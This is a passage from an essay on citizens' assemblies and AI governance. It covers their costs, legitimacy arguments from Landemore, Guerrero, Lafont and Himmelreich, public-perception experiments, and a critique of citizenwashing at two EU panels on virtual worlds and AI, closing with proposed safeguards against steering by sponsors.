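Full-scale assemblies cost about €1.8 million on average, according to the OECD, but costs vary widely. France's Convention had a budget of about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 per member. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members and met over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. The British assembly was shorter and had a less ambitious task, but it produced more than 50 recommendations in a 556-page report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Three organisations ran France's Convention, while one charity, Involve, led the British assembly.

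Turning a report into law can take longer than writing it. Members of the French climate assembly worked for nine months, and parliament passed the climate law 13 months later. Organisers of an assembly on AI should therefore budget for staff to track the recommendations for at least a year after the last session.

Meeting online changes an assembly's schedule. Peter MacLeod, who chaired Canada's assemblies on online harms and disinformation, describes in the collection by Barry and colleagues how the pandemic forced the first assembly online in 2020. Six planned days in person became 32 virtual sessions across five time zones. Members had fewer chances for informal conversation, some struggled with the technology, and the many hours on Zoom tired people. The organisers responded by holding shorter sessions and letting members watch expert testimony in their own time.

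Online assemblies save money on travel but spend some of it elsewhere. Take a 40-person assembly planned for three weekends, with invented but plausible prices:

| Item | In person, 6 days | Online, 32 short sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, hotels and meals (€350 per member per weekend) | €42,000 | none |
| Venue (€2,000 a day) | €12,000 | none |
| Five facilitators (€400 a day or €150 a session) | €12,000 | €24,000 |
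| Technical helper (€150 a session) | none | €4,800 |
| Laptops and internet access for eight members | none | €4,000 |
| Total | €66,000 | €32,800 |

The online version saves €33,200. The lottery, members' pay, briefing papers, experts and organising staff would cost about the same either way. If the whole in-person assembly cost €300,000, going online would save about 11%, which is a poor reason on its own to give up meeting face to face. The saving would grow with the distance members had to travel, so it would matter much more for a global assembly.

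All members of Canada's second assembly, in 2021, started online and then met in Ottawa, where they got to know each other better and settled their recommendations. MacLeod said the hard part was making sure the online discussions fed into the final agreement.

A body supervising the fraud software could divide its work in a similar way. Its 24 members might review each quarter's figures in a two-hour video call and meet in person for two days a year, before any decision on renewal. Paying each member €100 a day, with a call counted as half a day, would cost €9,600 a year. Employing a secretary and a statistician would cost many times that amount.

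## Whether an assembly may speak for the public

A law can give an assembly any power from advising to making binding decisions, but that doesn't mean the assembly ought to have that power or that the public will accept what it decides. Political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean both a justified right to decide or advise for others and the public's belief that a body has that right. A body can have one without the other. For example, an assembly nobody has heard of may have a good claim to advise on welfare software because it was carefully run, and a popular assembly may have been steered by the department that paid for it.

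### Landemore's argument from equality

Landemore's claim that varied groups solve problems well is only part of her case. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she also argues from political equality. In outline, the argument runs:

1. In a democracy, citizens should have an equal chance of holding power as well as an equal vote.
2. Elections don't give them that chance, because winning takes money, contacts and self-confidence that few people have.
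3. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and regular rotation passes the seats around.
4. People can authorise representatives they didn't personally choose, if a majority has agreed to the system that selects them.
5. A lottery-chosen body that deliberates well and stays open to outside contributions may therefore decide for everyone else.

The claim about elections is hard to dispute, but an equal chance of being selected by lottery is a very small chance. If a country of 10 million adults filled 100 seats a year by lottery, 6,000 people would serve over 60 years, or at most about one adult in 1,700, and nearly everyone would go through life without serving. It isn't obvious that this is more equal than an election, which gives each voter a tiny but certain share of power rather than a tiny chance of a large one. The chances also stop being equal when people can decline, because volunteers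 differ from everyone else and quotas favour groups with few volunteers.

The authorisation condition matters more for AI. A university centre convened the Swiss assembly on AI, and no majority of Swiss citizens agreed to let it represent them. East Belgium's system has a better claim because an elected parliament created it by law. By Landemore's argument, the assemblies held on AI so far could advise but had no right to decide.

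### Guerrero's lottery-chosen legislatures

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, would replace elected legislatures. His argument, in *Against Elections* (2014) and the book *Lottocracy* (2024), is mainly about results. Elections are supposed to produce good laws because voters can remove politicians who serve them badly. This requires voters to know what their representatives did and to judge it, and he argues that most voters can't do either on complicated subjects. Companies and lobby groups do follow the details, and they can reward politicians with money and support, so politicians answer to them instead.

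Guerrero's alternative is a separate legislature for each subject, such as agriculture or health care. Each would have about 300 members chosen by lottery to serve three years, with 100 replaced every year. Members would hear experts, consult the public and pass laws. They would not have to pay for campaigns or run for re-election, so lobbyists would have less to offer them.

AI fits his description of where elections fail, because the subject is technical and a few rich companies have a lot at stake. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) cites research showing that large technology companies were heavily involved while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Choosing members by lottery removes campaign funding as a route to influence, but companies can still supply an assembly with witnesses, demonstrations or briefing papers.

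Dividing the work by subject also causes trouble. Rules on AI affect jobs, electricity, copyright and defence, so a legislature for AI would constantly make decisions that other legislatures had to pay for, and somebody would have to settle the disputes. Guerrero's criticism of elections doesn't prove that lotteries would do better. No country has handed its lawmaking to bodies chosen by lottery, so there are no results to compare.

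### Lafont's objection and how far it reaches

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that giving such bodies the power to decide would make a country less democratic. Her argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) has four steps:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they live under as reasonable, or challenge them effectively when they can't.
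2. Assembly members change their minds as they learn, which is the purpose of holding an assembly. By the end, they no longer think like the public they came from.
3. People outside haven't heard the same evidence and arguments, so they can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.
4. If the decision binds them anyway, they have to obey people they didn't choose and can't remove, without knowing whether they agree with them.

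Lafont calls this blind deference. Petit and Oleart quote her conclusion: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

In the invented review of clinic closures, which illustrates the third step, 17 of the 24 members backed the same plan. Even if the panel were a random sample, that result would be compatible with between about 51% and 85% of residents agreeing after the same four days. A particular resident, who may own a car, learns little from it about what they would have thought.

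One reply is that people already defer to members of parliament, judges and regulators. Lafont answers that voters can remove members of parliament, and that parties have to defend their programmes in public. This answer is strong against Guerrero, whose legislators would face no election, but weaker against an assembly that works like a regulator, because voters don't elect the head of a data protection authority either. Instead, parliament can change a regulator's powers and courts can review its decisions, and a law could put an assembly under the same checks.

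Another reply is that people can defer to an assembly without doing so blindly. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that people can use a mini-public as a trusted source of information when they lack the time to study an issue. Its members have no career to protect and nothing to sell. Readers in Colorado used the panel's statement on food labels somewhat like this, without just copying its verdict. But they were free to disagree because they still had a vote. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for assemblies that inform a decision than for assemblies that make one.

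Lafont accepts uses of that kind. She thinks people outside an assembly can use its findings to challenge majority opinion, to show that politicians have departed from what the public wants, or to raise a subject that most people haven't considered. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) similarly points out that most assemblies only advise, although critics say they take power from elected representatives. It reports that this criticism contributed to the British Labour Party dropping its plans for assemblies.

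Lafont's objection therefore doesn't apply to a panel that publishes a review and leaves the decision to others, but it can apply if the panel's advice becomes the decision in practice. One can check by asking whether someone outside the panel who disagrees can still change the result through ordinary politics.

For the welfare office's fraud software, a duty to reply passes the check easily, because the minister still decides and voters can blame the minister. A power to delay a new version passes if the delay is short. An assembly rule that takes effect after 60 days unless the minister vetoes it is a closer case. A busy minister might let the rule through unread, and it would then bind claimants although no elected person had considered it. Requiring a vote in parliament would fix this but remove the protection against stalling. A binding order to switch the software off fails the check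 unless parliament or a referendum can reverse it.

Even purely advisory recommendations can shut down an argument if officials present them as the public's decision. A minister who tells protesting claimants that "the public has already decided" is asking them to defer to 40 assembly members. An assembly can make this harder by printing its vote count and the minority's reasons on the first page of its report.

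### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the wider demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) gives five reasons:

- Many decisions about AI don't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
- Legislatures, agencies and other institutions already govern much of what participation would cover.
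- Taking part uses up time and money, which creates injustices of its own.
- Participants may concentrate on some moral problems and overlook others.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out policy.

His objections are convincing against a citizens' vote on every model and design choice. There would be far too many decisions for separate panels, and most of the effort would go into decisions that harm nobody. He is also right about remedies. A woman whom software has wrongly accused of fraud needs her money back and perhaps a court hearing, even if 60% of a panel had approved the software's error rate.

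The objections are weaker against a few well-chosen assemblies. A welfare office can cut off people's income, and that kind of public power needs justifying. Green's study of human oversight shows that existing institutions don't always oversee such power adequately. Paying 40 members for their time is fairer than an open consultation, which favours people with free evenings. Requiring an assembly to report before an agency may buy or renew its software would arguably be one of the improvements to administration that Himmelreich wants.

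Frontier models are a harder case. A company that writes rules for its own chatbot isn't a government, but a model used by a billion people can affect many who never agreed to its rules. That is a reason for some kind of public control, but an assembly would still need a law or a contract to give it authority over the company.

### What people outside an assembly think of it

Whether people see an assembly as legitimate is easier to study. Researchers typically show people a short description of a political decision, vary who made it, and ask how fair or acceptable they find it.

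*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, 2023) describes an experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium that compared an ordinary decision by elected politicians with one on which a mini-public had advised. Political support tended to be higher than under the ordinary procedure when the government fully adopted the mini-public's recommendations, and lower when it didn't adopt them. An authority that asks an assembly for advice and then ignores it may therefore end up with less support than if it had never asked.

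People also care about what an assembly is likely to decide. Jean-Benoit Pilet, Damien Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed representative samples in 15 Western European countries. Support for assemblies was strongest among people who had less education, doubted their own political competence or distrusted elites. Some of that support depended on whether they expected an assembly to produce policies they liked. The survey can't establish that this expectation caused the support, because people who already like assemblies may assume that one would agree with them.

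To separate approval of the procedure from approval of the result, an experiment has to vary both. In an invented example, four groups read that either ministers or an assembly decided the future of the fraud software, and that the result was either the one they wanted or the opposite. They then rate the decision's fairness out of 10:

| Who decided | Welcome result | Unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
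| Ministers | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Assembly | 7.0 | 5.0 |

Having an assembly decide instead of ministers adds half a point among people who like the result and a full point among people who don't. Liking the result adds at least two points, so people care more about what was decided than about who decided it. The averages alone, 6.0 for the assembly and 5.25 for ministers, don't show this. The column for unwelcome results matters most, because people rarely need persuading to accept a decision they wanted.

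A written description also ensures that everyone in the experiment knows about the assembly, but outside the experiment far from everyone does. Belgium's national panel on AI in 2024 invited the press to every weekend, but very few journalists came, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The members wrote in their introduction that the lack of interest surprised them. Most Belgians had never heard of the panel, so they could not have had a view on whether to believe in it.

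Members came to think better of citizens' panels. Their average belief that randomly chosen citizens can develop a vision on complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. Their trust in the Belgian government barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0, and their trust in the European institutions fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.4. Taking part seems to have improved their opinion of panels much more than of the authorities that might act on the results, but the organisers had no comparison group to confirm this.

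An authority can increase the public's belief in a policy without giving the public more say over it. Critics call it citizenwashing when an authority uses a participation exercise to lend public approval to a policy that participants couldn't really change.

### The two EU panels

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, researchers at two Brussels universities, accuse two panels of citizenwashing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, convened the first, the European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds, to discuss the metaverse and similar technologies. It met over three weekends between February and April 2023. The panel aimed for 150 members from all 27 member states, and between 127 and 139 attended each weekend. The second, a Belgian panel on AI, had 60 members and met over three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where national ministers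 meet.

The same French consultancy, Missions Publiques, helped to organise both panels. It had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the subject was chosen. Petit and Oleart argue that the panels built support for policies that already favoured large technology companies. They say organisers steered the panels through the way they framed the subject, ran the sessions and used the results.

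### How the organisers framed the subject

The Commission asked its members what vision, principles and actions "should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". This assumes that virtual worlds will be developed. Missions Publiques' *Here’s what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse* likewise describes the task as helping policymakers to shape the technology's future. The first benefit the briefing document described was trying on clothes while shopping online. Members who thought the EU shouldn't spend money on virtual worlds had no obvious place to say so.

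DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy, helped to run the citizens' panel whose recommendations were meant to inform a policy it later wrote. According to the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), DG Connect officials sat on the committee that ran the panel and helped to draft the panel's remit and recruit its speakers. One of them also worked alongside the five outside experts who checked that the information was balanced.

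The Belgian organisers took almost the opposite approach. They gave members no initial briefing on what AI is, because they thought any presentation would frame the discussion, and they let members choose the themes. But members spent the first afternoon watching demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and Petit and Oleart think these took the place of a briefing. Organisers also handed out a list of books and films that offered little between industry views of AI and dystopian fiction. It included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft AI, along with *Blade Runner 2049* and the television series *Black Mirror*.

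Both panels went partly beyond the framing they were given. The virtual worlds panel proposed "freedom of choice" as one of eight values, and defined it to mean that people who stay out of virtual worlds should suffer no disadvantage. In doing so, the panel came close to questioning whether the technology is inevitable.

### What happened in the sessions

Members of the virtual worlds panel put questions to the experts on the last day of the first weekend. The experts answered in a short session shared with a comedy troupe, which improvised responses to the same questions. The members had already made the collages of good and bad futures on which Petit and Oleart say the final recommendations rested. On the second-to-last day of the panel, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. The Commission counts more than 150 written questions over the three weekends, 30 of which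 received written answers between the first and second weekends.

A Renault manager spoke at the second weekend, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about the company's "industrial metaverse". Nobody offered a critical view of it. The rest of the witness list was more mixed. The European Commission lists as experts eight of its own officials, eight outside speakers and the five outside members of the expert committee. The outside speakers included a citizens' rights group, a member of a consortium of investigative journalists, Renault and the consultancy Accenture, but no trade union.

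At the Belgian panel, a member pointed out that speakers on AI in defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. A moderator interrupted the member and called on someone else, although the expert later briefly acknowledged the point. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. The organisers' list of speakers and advisers includes two people from Microsoft and one from Agoria, the Belgian technology industry federation, but nobody from a trade union or a digital rights group. A third Microsoft employee sat on the seven-member committee that oversaw the panel.

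The most serious finding is that the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion, because they were worried about how critical members had been early on, as they told the researchers. Correcting an imbalance among the experts would have been reasonable, but no expert had put forward a fundamental criticism of AI, so the organisers were correcting the members' own views.

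Members became more favourable to AI. On the organisers' questionnaire, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. The organisers report this as a 26% rise, although it is 46% of the starting score. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers present the change as proof that citizens' panels transform people, but the same change would be expected if the experts were too optimistic, and the questionnaire results are consistent with both explanations.

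### What the panels recommended and who used it

Petit and Oleart find the results largely in line with existing EU policy. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. By their count, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

The count of binding measures is too low. It includes only Recommendation 12, which would oblige manufacturers to make equipment that people can recycle or repair. But Recommendation 7 also called for a "mandatory" mechanism for consent to data use, with new regulations to impose it on companies. Recommendation 1 would restrict access to the EU market for countries that don't respect European labour law. Recommendation 9 would require any AI that supports the police in virtual worlds to be publicly owned, and rule out putting a private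 company in charge. These demands are inconsistent with a purely pro-business outlook.

The Commission's response to the list supports the accusation better. It said its new policy addressed five of the 23 recommendations: funding for virtual worlds, joint forums with companies and researchers, teacher training, health, and making the EU a pioneer. It pointed to existing or proposed laws for some other concerns, and said it based the selection on the EU's legal powers and available resources. It gave no separate reason for setting aside the public ownership of police AI or the limits on market access. Members may have heard more at an online feedback event they attended in February 2024.

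The Commission gave the citizens' report its own chapter in the staff document accompanying the policy, the European Commission's *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023). It also cited the panel to support its own position. When the European Parliament called for virtual worlds to be accessible to everyone, the European Commission (2024) replied that it fully agreed and that the principle was "also an outcome of the Citizens' Panel". In April 2025 the Commission launched an online toolbox of guidance for users and presented it as bringing the recommendations "to life", according to EU Reporter (2025), but the toolbox was much less than the members had asked for.

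The Belgian results fit the accusation less well. Members did want heavy investment in European AI and looser limits on public investment in it. But their text contradicts Petit and Oleart's further claim that economic proposals left little attention for ethical, social and environmental effects. In one of the nine messages, which is entirely about the environment, members propose financial penalties for suppliers whose systems fail an assessment of their costs and benefits to society. In another, they call AI monopolies unsustainable and a danger to democracy, and suggest exploring a universal basic income. They also objected that the AI Act treated deepfakes as low-risk.

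The organisers publicised this criticism. In *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union said there was "still some distance" between the members' concerns and the Act. Belgium had just helped to conclude the negotiations on that law, so its willingness to publish the criticism suggests that it was not using the panel to win approval for the law.

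But the members had no chance of changing the Act, because negotiators had reached agreement in December 2023, two months before the first session. The organisers told Wetherall-Grujić that they weren't trying to replace legislators, and hoped the findings would influence the EU's strategic agenda on AI. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, promised that the panel's vision would inform Belgian and European policy, but nobody had to reply to any of the nine messages.

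### What observation can and cannot prove

Petit and Oleart attended every weekend of both panels. They compared their field notes with each other and with other observers, interviewed organisers and talked to members. Their observations are good evidence of what happened at the panels. If both researchers saw a moderator cut a member off, it very probably happened, and a survey of satisfied members would not have revealed it. At the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking small groups, though they heard similar arguments from Dutch speakers in the full sessions.

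Petit and Oleart's judgements are easier to question than their observations. They write, for example, that the Belgian panel tested AI transcription "unsuccessfully". The organisers report that recordings from a laptop on the table were unreliable, but that the room's professional microphones gave excellent results and AI summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. The organisers had reasons to present the test as a success, and Petit and Oleart may have seen only the part that failed, so either account alone would mislead a reader.

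Observation also can't establish what members would have recommended with different organisers. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy isn't a problem in itself. It is also weak evidence of steering. Suppose a steered panel would agree with official policy 90% of the time, and a free one 70% of the time because the policy is fairly popular. Someone who initially put the chance of steering at 50% should raise it only to 56% if the panel agreed with the policy, and lower it to 25% if the panel criticised it. The Belgian members expressed both agreement and criticism, so their conclusions alone reveal little about whether they were steered.

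The drafts would be better evidence than the final text. If critical passages appeared after the second Belgian weekend and disappeared after the new experts spoke at the third, that would point much more directly to steering. The facilitators kept written records of each group's work, so an independent researcher could check for this. Paired panels would be a stronger test, with the organiser choosing the witnesses for one and a critic of the policy choosing them for the other.

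Intent is even harder to prove. Petit and Oleart associate citizenwashing with deceptive motives, but a rushed timetable and a wish to keep members entertained could produce the same comedy session. Under the simpler definition, which concerns only how an authority uses a panel, the accusation fits the virtual worlds panel fairly well. The Commission closed off the basic question, took up the recommendations that suited it and then cited the panel in support of its position. The Belgian panel was poorly balanced and had no power, but it criticised the AI Act more than it approved of it.

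*Assessing the European Citizens' Panels* (2023), published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, is more sympathetic. It finds huge potential in the Commission's panels but calls for greater ambition. This view is compatible with most of what Petit and Oleart saw, and they too say they aren't rejecting deliberative democracy as a whole.

### Safeguards against steering by the sponsor

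The clearest remedy is to stop the department that owns a policy from writing the question. A council of former assembly members could write it instead, as in East Belgium. The wording should let members reject the policy. "How much public money, if any, should go into virtual worlds, and on what conditions?" would have let members discuss the Commission's plans without having to accept them. A majority of members should also be able to add a question, because the people who write a mandate can't foresee everything that matters.

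DG Connect and Microsoft both had something useful to tell the members, but they should have done so as witnesses. Neither should have had a seat on a committee that ran or oversaw the panel. Each witness should tell members who employs them and what they stand to gain, and any promotional material should come with a reply from a critic of equal standing. A union representative from a car factory would have been a good choice to reply to the Renault film. Unions and civil society groups should also be able to submit evidence without an invitation. This would partly answer Petit and Oleart's complaint that panels push aside the organisations through which people normally contest policy.

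Adding critics can also tilt a panel. An organiser who found members too enthusiastic about AI and brought in three pessimists for the last weekend would be doing what the Belgian organisers did, in reverse. Organisers should therefore publish the witness list before the first session, change it later only if members ask for another witness or one drops out, and record the reason for every change.

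Members need protection during the sessions too. A moderator sometimes has to stop a speaker to keep to time, so unanswered questions should go on a public list, and each should get a written reply before members start drafting. This would also have dealt with the late answers at the virtual worlds panel. In the first hour, members should be given a definition of the subject agreed by experts who otherwise disagree.

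Both panels were more open than many government committees. The European Commission (2023) announced that it would stream the full sessions online, and outside researchers could sit in on the small groups. It allowed at most three observers per group so that members would feel free to speak. Recording every conversation would make members less comfortable speaking, but organisers can publish the briefing papers, the questions and each draft without naming anyone.

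The authority should publish its replies to all the recommendations in a single table. Officials who cite a recommendation in support of a policy should link to the table, so that a reader who learns that the panel supported accessibility can also see what happened to its other demands. In February 2026, Missions Publiques brought back members of a later Commission panel, on energy efficiency, to hear what had become of their 13 recommendations. Its account, *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies* (2026), is enthusiastic, but the company depends on such panels for its income, so an auditor with no financial interest in them should check the claims.

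To make citizenwashing much easier to detect, the authority should also publish its current plans before the first session, marking which parts are settled and which it is willing to change. If the Commission had written in February 2023 that it intended to fund virtual worlds whatever the panel said, members could have decided whether the remaining questions were worth giving up three weekends. Researchers could also have compared the plans with the final policy to see what, if anything, the panel had changed.
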